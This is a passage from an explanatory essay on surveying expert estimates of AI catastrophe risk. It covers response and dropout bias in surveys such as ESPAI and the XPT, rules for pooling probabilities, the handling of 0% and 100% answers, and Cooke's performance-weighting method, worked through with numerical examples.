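| 3 | 33% | 11% | 18% |

Christiano thinks a ratio of 2 or 3 is implausible, because the invitation gave people little to react to and even the most different demographic groups differed by a factor of only about 1.5. He therefore guesses that the true share could be 30% or 50%. This seems reasonable, though a difference between junior and senior researchers is weak evidence of how strongly beliefs affect responses. Even with a ratio of 3, almost one researcher in five would give at least a 10% chance of disaster.

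Differences in response rates could more easily change the median of 5%. On the question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. By the same formula, if those people were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the rest, their share of everyone invited would be below half, and the median would be below 5%. Christiano considers a difference of that size ordinary.

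AI Impacts points out that campaigners can't have produced the 5% median, because it was the same among respondents who had thought little about the subject. People who find talk of very powerful AI believable may still be slightly more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future. Even if they were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, the corrected median would be only just below 5%. Correcting for non-response could plausibly lower the median to 3% or 4%, but the effect would have to be much stronger to bring it down to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

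When few people answer a survey, a small difference in enthusiasm between groups could produce a large bias. For worried people to be three times as likely to answer ESPAI, 33% of them would have to respond, compared with 11% of everyone else. With an overall response rate of 4%, the same ratio would require only about 9% and 3%.

Comparing surveys doesn't settle how large the bias is. Zhang and others' 2019 survey had a response rate of 20%, higher than the 2023 ESPAI's, and a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. That fits the idea that a higher response rate brings in people who are less worried. But the 2016 ESPAI also had a higher response rate than the 2023 one, and its median was 5%.

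### Who stays

In the 2023 ESPAI, 95% of people who started the survey finished it, and those who saw a typical question nearly always answered it. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried. The median would still be 5%. In 2022, only 73% finished. If everyone who dropped out that year was less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median would be about the 31st percentile of the remaining answers, so dropouts could have skewed the 2022 result more.

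The XPT has no such protection for its experts, about half of whom dropped out. If every dropout had been less worried than every expert who finished, the median of everyone who started would be below or near the lowest estimate among the finishers. That is very unlikely, and the dropouts may just have been busy. One participant who stayed mentioned a sense of commitment, the prize money and a belief in the value of forecasting, none of which is obviously connected to fear of AI. Experts who left after the first stage had already made some forecasts, so the organisers could check whether they were less worried.

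People also leave professions. In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their current field and 48% of those with twenty or more. This may be because worried researchers are more likely to leave, or because newcomers arrived with different views. Marks said that senior staff at Anthropic were generally more concerned. Surveying only senior people would therefore slightly lower the estimate among AI researchers as a whole but, if Marks is right, raise it at Anthropic.

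### What reweighting can repair

Pollsters often correct a sample by giving extra weight to groups that responded at lower rates. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Blake suggested doing this for ESPAI but expected only small effects.

He is probably right. Suppose half of all researchers studied in Asia but only 45% of respondents did, and that 50% of the Asian respondents and 35% of the others give at least a 10% chance of disaster. The unweighted share is 41.8%, and reweighting raises it to 42.5%. (The direction is realistic, since ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% in Europe and North America.)

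Reweighting assumes that the people who respond within each group are like those who don't. Suppose instead that, in both regions, people who give a probability of at least 10% are twice as likely to respond. Then the true share is about 27%, and reweighting has moved the estimate slightly further from it. Weighting by region, gender or employer can't correct a bias that exists within each of those groups.

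A higher response rate limits the possible bias without any such assumption. If 15% of researchers respond and 40% of them give at least 10%, the true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the non-respondents would give at least 10%, to 91%, if all of them would. With a response rate of 60%, the range would be 24% to 64%, and with 90%, it would be 36% to 46%.

Raising the response rate is hard. The 2023 organisers found that offering $50 got substantially more responses than offering nothing, but Grace says that when they offered $100 the year before, it "if anything" lowered the rate. lilly doubted this and suggested inviting 4,000 random researchers and offering them $100 each. If 30% responded, the payments would total $120,000, compared with about $139,000 in 2023. That response rate would be an improvement, but the range would still run from 12% to 82%.

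Following up a random sample of non-respondents would be more useful. The organisers could choose 500 of them, telephone each one and ask only the extinction question. If 25% of them gave at least 10%, the estimate for all researchers would be

0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 25% ≈ 27%

This works only if nearly all of the 500 answer. Otherwise the people who refuse twice could cause the same bias again.

Another option is to invite randomly chosen researchers to join a panel that answers surveys on many subjects. If they join before they know that AI catastrophe will be one of the subjects, their views on it can hardly affect who joins. If members later drop out, the organiser can compare their earlier answers with those of the members who stayed. LEAP also allows this comparison because it surveys the same people repeatedly, but the Forecasting Research Institute chose its experts instead of drawing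 them at random.

Random sampling also requires a list to draw from. Conference programmes provide one for machine learning researchers, and pollsters have address lists for the public, but there is no agreed list of people who understand AI risk.

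## Extreme answers and the gap between mean and median

A few members of a sample can account for most of its average, even if the sample represents its group perfectly. The 1,321 machine learning researchers who answered ESPAI's general extinction question gave answers from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that at least one in twenty gave an answer that rounds to 0%, and at least one in twenty said 70% or more. The highest twentieth of the answers therefore contributes at least 3.5 percentage points to the 16.2% mean, while the median is 5%.

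Most people in most groups think AI catastrophe is unlikely. Answers can be much further above a low probability than below it, so the high answers pull the mean above the median. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed was an exception, because its answers centred on 50%.

Seeing earlier estimates may add to the clusters of answers at round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The XPT's background material listed seven earlier forecasts of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated a published estimate of 10% as the pessimists' figure and hadn't wanted to go above it.

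### The spread within a group

Seven XPT participants put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, with a median of 1%.

The high answers are far from that median in percentage points, while the low ones are all within a point of it. The low answers are much further away in ratios, since 37% is 37 times the median but one in a million is a ten-thousandth of it. A pooling rule that works in percentage points therefore gives the most influence to people who are very worried, and one that works in ratios gives the most to people who are very confident that no catastrophe will happen. Expressed as a risk per year, and excluding answers of zero, the same answers have a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055%, so the highest figure is 22 times the lowest.

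titotal plotted the XPT answers group by group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, even without the zeros. Nearly all the AI experts were between one in a thousand and near certainty, though two were far lower. The 15 people who specialised in existential risk in general differed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

Ratios can exaggerate a disagreement, though. Two people who say one in a billion and one in 100 billion differ by a factor of 100 but would support the same policies. The middle half of the AI experts' answers runs from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, and that disagreement matters much more.

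Language models' answers vary much less than people's. Kauk put ESPAI's question to 241 models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The mean was 10.2% and the median 10%, so an organiser who polled only models could use either. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, though. 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written.

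### Ten answers

Suppose ten people give the probability of an AI catastrophe as 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 17.2%, which is higher than eight of the ten answers. The two highest answers account for 81% of the mean, and without them the mean would be 4%.

The geometric mean of odds is 0, because one person said 0%. If the organiser enters that answer as 0.01% instead, the result is 3.4%.

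Another option is a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed number of answers at each end and averages the rest. Without the highest and lowest answers, the mean of the other eight is 10.3%.

Each row of the table shows how each result changes when only one person's answer changes, starting from the version with 0.01% in place of 0%.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Trimmed mean |
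|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 5% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 17.2% | 5% | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| 90% becomes 99.99% | 18.2% | 5% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| 50% becomes 10% | 13.2% | 5% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| One 5% becomes 10% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 10.9% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the people with high answers, and someone with a very low answer can't noticeably reduce it by going even lower. The same change can reduce the geometric mean of odds by a third. People who are confident the probability is near zero therefore have the most influence on the geometric mean, although someone almost certain of doom can also double it. The median depends on the people in the middle. Trimming removes the influence of the most extreme person at each end, but the trimmed mean then depends heavily on the next most extreme answer, and it halves if the person who said 50% says 10% instead.

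The median can also jump between round numbers, as it did in ESPAI. If three more people joined the ten and each said 10% or more, the median would double from 5% to 10%.

### The case for the mean

The mean is the right rule if exactly one of the ten people has the right model of AI, and each is equally likely to be that person. The probability of catastrophe then has a one-in-ten chance of being 90%, a one-in-ten chance of being 50%, and so on, which makes the overall probability 17.2%. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 1.4 billion. A government that used the median would plan for 400 million. On these assumptions, the two highest answers should have a large influence on the estimate, because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that one of those two people is right.

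*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, makes this argument and adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not on their logarithms. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of someone who can take a prize worth 10 or gamble on one worth 500. One expert puts the chance of winning the gamble at 10% and another at 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth 25, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1%, which makes it worth 5. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the mean hardly changes, but under the geometric mean of odds the gamble would be a bad choice even if the prize were a thousand times larger. Ord finds that crazy, since one of the two experts still puts the chance of winning at 10%. It seems equally unwise to let one person's extreme confidence cancel out another's serious worry when human survival is at stake.

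A commenter on the essay replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at one in 10. The mean is about one in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain even though the tenth person is wrong.

Another commenter pointed out that the tenth person could equally be the only one who is right. Suppose the question is whether someone will catch a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people estimate the odds from the length of the sequence and get about one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says one in 10. The numbers are the same as in the lottery, so an organiser who sees only the numbers can't know whether to listen to the tenth person.

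Using the mean for AI catastrophe therefore requires judging that people who give high answers are about as likely to be right as everyone else.

### The case for the median

An extreme answer may not reflect what the respondent believes about AI. They might type 90 to mean a 90% chance that humanity survives, choose 0% to protest the question, or pick a number without reading the question. XPT participants recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, and one who put the number of humans yet to live at under 100.

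ESPAI's questions about timing show how a few extreme answers can make a mean unusable. The survey asked some respondents how many years it would take for there to be a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answer as 40 years and the mean as about 508,000 years.

A mistaken probability can't distort the mean as much, because it can't exceed 100%. One mistaken answer of 100% among ESPAI's 1,321 adds less than 0.08 points to the mean, so mistakes matter only if they are common. If the careful respondents had a mean of 5% and everyone else typed a random number from 0 to 100, about a quarter of all respondents would have to be typing at random to produce the actual mean of 16.2%. About 7.5% of all answers would then be above 70%, but Kauk's figures imply that no more than 5% were. Random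 answers could explain part of the gap between ESPAI's mean and median, but probably not all of it.

The median is also the same whether the organiser works in probabilities or odds, so nobody has to decide which scale is right. An answer of 0% isn't a problem either, because it counts as one low answer whatever the person meant by it.

The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. If 51 people say 1% and 49 say 99%, the median is 1%, and a legislator who saw only that figure would not know that nearly half the group expects a disaster.

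Trimming is a compromise, but the amount to trim is arbitrary. In the ten-answer example, leaving out one answer at each end gives 10.3%, and leaving out two at each end gives 5.3%. The organiser should decide how many to trim before seeing the answers and always trim both ends, because dropping only the 50% and the 90% would exclude people for what they concluded.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

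Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it has done well in tests. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. A reader of Sevilla's post then tested the rules on about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. With equal weights, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138 (lower is better).

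Sevilla's other main argument concerns new evidence. Suppose two people say 1% and 50%, and then everyone learns something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The organiser could pool the old answers and double the pooled odds, or let each person update and pool the new answers. The geometric mean of odds gives 16.7% either way. The mean of the probabilities gives 40.6% by the first method and 34.3% by the second, which is a problem because the order of the steps shouldn't matter. Statisticians call the geometric mean's consistency here "external Bayesianity".

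Both arguments have good replies. The geometric rule usually gives a result closer to 0 or 1 than the mean, so it will score better whenever forecasters' probabilities are too close to 50%, as those of Metaculus users were before 2020. Sevilla tested this by moving each rule's results towards 0 or 1 by the amount that worked best for that rule. The two rules then tied on the Brier score, but the geometric rule stayed ahead on a different score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Forecasters' caution therefore seems to explain only part of its advantage.

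However, nobody knows whether people are too timid or too bold about AI catastrophe. The tests also provide little evidence about answers as extreme as one in a million. The rules differ most when some answers are tiny, and a few hundred ordinary forecasting questions can't show whether people who give such answers deserve their influence on the pooled estimate.

As for external Bayesianity, new evidence should also change how much the organiser trusts each person. If one of the two had predicted the new development and the other had thought it very unlikely, the first person's estimate should count for more afterwards. The geometric rule ignores this in the example, because it keeps their weights equal.

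*Average probabilities, not log odds* also raises a consistency problem with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%. The organiser can rescale them to 100%, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two. A survey that divided AI catastrophe by cause could have this problem.

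Sevilla has since added exceptions. An organiser should use the mean if the answers come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. If some outliers are badly calibrated, the organiser should remove them or, if that isn't possible, use a rule that is less sensitive to them, such as the median. This is sensible advice, but the original difficulty remains for AI catastrophe, because nobody can measure the calibration of someone who puts the probability at one in a million.

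Ord has an example in which every average fails. Ann, Bob and Carol are each dealt one card at random from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Ann and Bob look only at their own cards, and each says that Carol has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so Carol must have it, and the right answer is 100%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 50%. Someone pooling the answers can work out the right one only by knowing that Ann and Bob had each seen their own card, which is a good reason to ask people who give extreme answers about AI how they arrived at them.

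### What to do with 0% and 100%

The geometric mean of odds is undefined for ESPAI's general question because some respondents said 0% and others said 100%. To use it, an organiser has to drop or change those answers.

Dropping the zeros is a poor solution. In the ten-answer example, leaving out the person who said 0% raises the geometric mean of odds to 6.4%, above the median. In the XPT, six of the seven people who said 0% were superforecasters, so dropping the zeros removes that group's lowest answers and leaves the other groups almost unchanged.

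The result also depends on what replaces a zero. In the example, replacing the zero with 0.01% gives 3.4%, and replacing it with 0.0001% gives 2.2%. One in 100 billion, the lowest answer above zero in the XPT, gives 0.7%. If a government would halt AI development only for a risk above 2%, the organiser's choice of what replaces one person's zero could determine whether it does.

Each answer of 0% has less effect in a larger survey, but the combined effect of the zeros stays the same if their share of the answers does. If 5% of respondents say 0%, entering their answers as 0.0001% instead of 0.01% lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth, whether there are a hundred respondents or ten thousand.

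Adamczewski met the same problem in ESPAI's data on timing and tried capping the extreme answers, which statisticians call winsorising. Raising answers below about 10% to 10%, and lowering those above about 90% to 90%, brought the geometric mean of odds close to the ordinary mean. The same cap gives 17.7% for the ten answers, which is also close to their ordinary mean. But it is useless for a risk that most people put at 5% or lower, because it raises all their answers to 10%. Adamczewski considers the choice of cap too subjective for a headline result.

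It would be better to find out what people mean by 0% or 100%. Hardly anyone can be certain that AI won't cause a catastrophe. A survey form could include a follow-up question for anyone who answers 0%, with the options "less than one in a thousand", "less than one in a million" and "impossible", and a matching question for anyone who answers 100%.

### Who gives extreme answers

The existing data don't show that the people at one end of the range knew less or took less care, which would give an organiser a reason to discount them.

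In Field's survey, which didn't ask for probabilities, the most concerned respondents knew more about AI safety than the least concerned, but were slightly less familiar with the basics of machine learning. Each side could use this to dismiss the other. Field attributes the second result to worried people thinking more about future systems than about existing ones.

It is also hard to judge how carefully respondents answered. XPT participants had months to correct a slip, so the remaining very low answers were probably not typing errors. Most ESPAI respondents filled in a short survey, so a surprising answer from one of them could easily be a slip.

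An organiser could measure how carefully people answered without judging their conclusions, by checking whether each person's probability for 2100 is at least as high as their probability for 2050, and whether they give a similar answer a week later. Kauk ran a similar repeat test on language models, asking each one five times. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, a single answer scored 0.54 and the average of five answers scored 0.85. The researchers ESPAI surveyed answered the extinction question only once, so nobody knows how many of those who said 90% would give the same answer again.

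### What to publish

An organiser who can't tell whether the extreme answers are insights or mistakes should show readers how many there are. The most useful chart is a histogram with the 0% and 100% answers in their own bars. If many answers are below 1%, the chart needs a second panel that spreads those answers out.

Grace and colleagues plot individual answers to ESPAI's question about good and bad outcomes and report the share of respondents above certain thresholds. Summarized the same way, the ten answers include eight of at least 1%, six of at least 5%, four of at least 10% and two of at least 50%. A legislator can learn more from these counts than from the mean of 17.2% or the median of 5%, and no one has to decide how to treat the answer of zero.

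When answers cluster at round numbers, the count for a threshold can depend heavily on whether it includes the threshold itself. In the ten-answer example, four people gave *at least* 10%, but only two gave *more than* 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same ESPAI results, and since many researchers answered exactly 10%, the two can't both be right. Thresholds that fall between the popular answers, such as 3%, 7% and 30%, would avoid the problem. The organiser should choose them before seeing the data, and include any level at which a policy decision would change.

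For reports with no room for a chart, Adamczewski suggests giving the median together with the middle half of the answers. The median expert gave a 20% probability that all human work would be automated by 2048, while a quarter of experts gave less than 1% and a quarter gave more than 60%. He had very little confidence that the median was a better choice than the mean, but very high confidence that reports should show the range.

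If an organiser still wants one number for ESPAI's researchers, the median (5%) better describes what a typical researcher thinks, and the mean (16.2%) is the better starting point for calculating expected harm. Printing both shows readers that some researchers are far more worried than most.

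## How weighting by past accuracy works

An answer of 90% or 0.1% doesn't show how well someone judges probabilities, so performance weighting tests this with seed questions. The standard version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Volcanologists used it in the mid-1990s, when the authorities on the Caribbean island of Montserrat needed to know whether to evacuate people. The group took only two hours to estimate the percentage chance of a violent explosion, according to Resources for the Future's *The Cooke Method*.

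### Measuring calibration

Most seed questions ask for a quantity. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness, which asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Each expert answers with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true number is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. An expert might answer 50, 300 and 900. The true number was 200, between that expert's lowest and middle numbers.

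The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N seed questions, let sₖ be the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ the share that should have. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the test statistic as

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

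where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval adds nothing. T is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the two sets of shares move apart. The calibration score is a p-value, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck. The organiser looks it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay each answer ten seed questions. One true value falls below Dana's 5% quantile, four fall in each of her two middle intervals, and one falls above her 95% quantile. Her T is

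20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) ≈ 0.89

and her calibration score is 0.83. Nobody can do better with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer interval.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Eli | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Fay | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

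If Fay were well calibrated, about nine of the ten true values would have fallen between her 5% and 95% quantiles, but only three did. Six fell within Eli's range. He is probably overconfident too, but ten questions are too few to be sure, so his score is a thousand times hers.

### From scores to weights

An expert could get good calibration by giving enormous ranges for almost everything, so Cooke also scores information, which measures how narrow the answers are. For each seed question, the organiser finds the smallest range that contains the true value and every expert's quantiles, then extends it by a tenth at both ends. If rₖ is the share of that range covered by interval k, the expert's information on the question is

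Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

and the information score is the average over all the seed questions. On a range from 0 to 100, Dana's quantiles might be 20, 50 and 80, which score 0.23. Eli's narrower 35, 50 and 65 score 0.79, and Fay's 45, 50 and 55 score 1.76.

An expert's unadjusted weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If these widths are typical of all their answers, Dana gets a weight of 0.19, Eli 0.08 and Fay 0.0002. Fay's answers are almost eight times as informative as Dana's, but Dana's calibration score is over 8,000 times Fay's, so Fay's narrow answers don't make up for her poor calibration.

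Finally, the organiser sets a cutoff. Anyone whose calibration score is below it gets a weight of zero, and the organiser rescales the other weights to add up to 1. The organiser tries different cutoffs, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of calibration and information. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove Fay and leave Dana with 70% of the weight and Eli with 30%. A cutoff of 0.2 would also remove Eli and give Dana all the weight.

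Suppose Dana puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%, Eli at 5% and Fay at 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 18.7%. With weights of 70% for Dana, 30% for Eli and zero for Fay, it is 2.2%. If Dana and Fay had swapped results on the seed questions, the pool would be 36.5%.

### How few experts carry the pool

Most experts do badly on the calibration test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, looked at 516 experts in 49 studies and found that only 133 had a calibration score of at least 0.05. Most studies had one or two such experts. Within a study, the best expert's score was usually at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

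One person can therefore end up with all the weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report on 33 studies. In 12 of them, the most commonly used version of the weights produced a pool identical to the best single expert's estimates. One of the 12, on tectonic hazards at possible radioactive waste sites in Japan, had consulted 21 experts.

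A study of melting ice sheets also shows how unstable the weights can be. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 experts at two workshops in 2018 how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea levels. The experts also answered 16 seed questions about glaciology, according to Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*. If the world warms by 5°C, the performance-weighted pool gives a median rise of 51 cm from the ice sheets by 2100 and a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Planners who build sea walls need the 5% figure, and Bamber and colleagues turned to experts because computer models of ice sheets couldn't yet supply it reliably.

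Cooke and colleagues later recalculated the weights of 20 of these experts using every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions, 560 sets in all. Eight experts received weight with at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the set. So leaving out three questions could change whose opinion made up the entire pool, even though the questions all came from the same field and the experts' answers stayed the same.

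### Whether it beats equal weights

Equal weighting is a serious alternative to weighting by past accuracy. Clemen (1989) reviewed the research on pooling in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones.

Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when both were scored on the seed questions that set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the organiser chose the weights to suit those questions. Robert Clemen made this objection in 2008, in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and tested the method differently. He removed each seed question in turn, recalculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the new pool predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 studies he tested this way, which could easily be chance.

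Cooke replied that removing questions one at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert says it lands heads 80% of the time, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well and get equal weight, so the pool gives tails a probability of 50%. If the organiser removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads appears to have done better and gets four fifths of the weight. The pool then gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing any toss shifts weight in this way toward the expert who gave its result the lower probability.

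The bias is real, but the example also shows a weakness in the weights. A single toss raised an expert's share from 50% to 80%, and a method that reacts so strongly to one result will often react to luck.

A fairer test is to remove several questions at once. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke then used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, averaging over every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis.

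On the test questions, the performance-weighted pools were slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, with an average calibration score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. They won because their ranges were narrower. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises the related objection that advocates of the method judge it by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights, which splitting the questions doesn't address.

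Other measures also favour performance weighting, though by less. Cooke and colleagues compared how far each pool's median was from the true value. A plain average of the experts' medians had an error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of a pool that gave every expert's full set of quantiles equal weight. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining those. The equal-weight pool's error was about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's, on the same questions used to calculate the weights.

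The experts who did best may still have just been lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among a study's experts a thousand times, creating imaginary experts with a mixture of everyone's answers. If experts didn't differ in skill, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts do seem to differ in skill, at least across questions about one field that they answer in one sitting.

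### Other ways to use a record

The Brier score is a simpler way to set weights when the seed questions have yes-or-no answers. An organiser could, for example, make each person's weight proportional to 1 divided by their average Brier score. The Brier score rewards honesty on every question, whereas Cooke's scores do so only over a long series.

Cooke objects that Brier scores can favour badly calibrated people. He imagines two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, with their forecasts spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days she gives 5%, and so on. The second is badly miscalibrated, because it never rains when he gives less than 50% and always rains when he gives more. But he has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 to her 0.17. Weights based on 1 divided by the score would give him two thirds of the total, while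 Cooke's calibration test would give him almost none.

Most people deciding whether to take an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster, who is always on the right side of 50%. Cooke uses the example to criticise the Brier score, but it better shows that the two scores reward different abilities. An organiser has to decide which ability matters for the question.

Another approach is to keep a small group of the best performers and count them equally. The psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick call this a select crowd, and suggest ranking people by recent accuracy and averaging the estimates of about the top five. Nobody can dominate the pool, and the organiser needs only to tell good forecasters from poor ones, not measure exactly how good each one is. Choosing superforecasters applies the same idea on a larger scale.

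David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting people by contribution, meaning how much worse the crowd's score would be without them. This can favour someone with a poor record who is right when everyone else is wrong. Suppose two events both happen. Two forecasters each gave the first event 90% and the second 40%, and a third forecaster gave them 30% and 90%. The third has the worst Brier score, 0.25 compared with 0.185 for each of the others. But the average of all three forecasters scores 0.139, and without the third it would score 0.185. Removing either of the others instead would hardly change the average's score.

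Budescu and Chen drop people whose contribution is negative and weight the rest by how much they contribute. In this example, that would give the third forecaster 91% of the weight and worsen the crowd's score to 0.22, because that forecaster is much less valuable almost alone than as one of three.

Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested two of these ideas in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, using yes-or-no questions from the IARPA forecasting tournament, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. They put the forecasters with the best Brier scores from one year into their own group, which did better than the other groups the next year. Applying Cooke's weights within that group improved its score slightly more, but neither difference was statistically significant. For events like these, using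 past accuracy seems to help a little, but far less than the huge differences between experts' calibration scores would suggest.

### One unlikely event

Cooke's method works best for quantities, but AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't. An organiser could still score people on quantities and apply the weights to their p(doom)s, as in the example with Dana, Eli and Fay. That assumes someone who gives good ranges for the number of contaminated beef samples is also good at judging small probabilities. The method's main advantage in testing, narrower ranges, also has no clear counterpart here, because a p(doom) is a single number. The nearest equivalent to a narrow range is a probability close to 0 or 1, and rewarding that would favour whoever was most certain.

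Cooke's method also has a version for events, in which experts sort each event into a probability bin, such as 0% to 10% or 10% to 20%. The organiser then checks how often the events in each bin happen. With bins that wide, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3% would both go into the lowest bin, so the test could never separate them.

Narrower bins need many more seed questions. Suppose an organiser finds 100 unrelated events that one expert puts at 3% each and another at 0.38%. If 3% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened, so that result would be evidence against the first expert's estimates. With ten such events, the chance would be 74%, and the organiser would learn almost nothing if none happened. The studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed used between 7 and 17 seed questions.

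More questions would help with ordinary seeds too. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Clemen thought the method probably needs more than ten, though each one takes experts' time. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. The panel got 85.9% right when the weights came from five seed questions per subject, and 87.4% when they came from fifty. Extra questions also make the test stricter. If Eli answered twenty questions instead of ten and his true values fell in the same proportions, his calibration score would drop from 0.10 to 0.006.

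Twenty questions about AI, however, may provide much less evidence of an expert's calibration than twenty independent questions would. Cooke's test assumes that the answers are independent, but benchmark scores, company revenues and spending on chips all depend on how fast AI is advancing. If progress is unexpectedly fast, the true values will be above most people's medians on nearly every question, and a well-calibrated expert will score badly because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations of related questions, the standard test rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo also calculates that if the underlying correlation between any two questions is at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones.

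### Who picks the seed questions

Seed questions should be closely related to what the organiser wants to know, according to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*. The ideal seed question has an answer that nobody knows yet but that everyone will know soon, according to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*. Glaciologists predicting the future of ice sheets could answer seed questions about the same ice sheets. AI catastrophe has no smaller version that happens every year, so an organiser must decide which ordinary events are most like it.

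The choice of questions can favour one group over another. Machine learning researchers would probably do best on questions about next year's benchmark scores, and geopolitical forecasters on questions about treaties and export controls. AI safety researchers might do best on questions about how often a new model will deceive its testers. All three subjects matter to whether AI causes a catastrophe, and nobody can show from past catastrophes which matters most. An organiser who thinks the danger is mainly technical will choose technical questions, and so give more weight to technical people without looking at anyone's p(doom).

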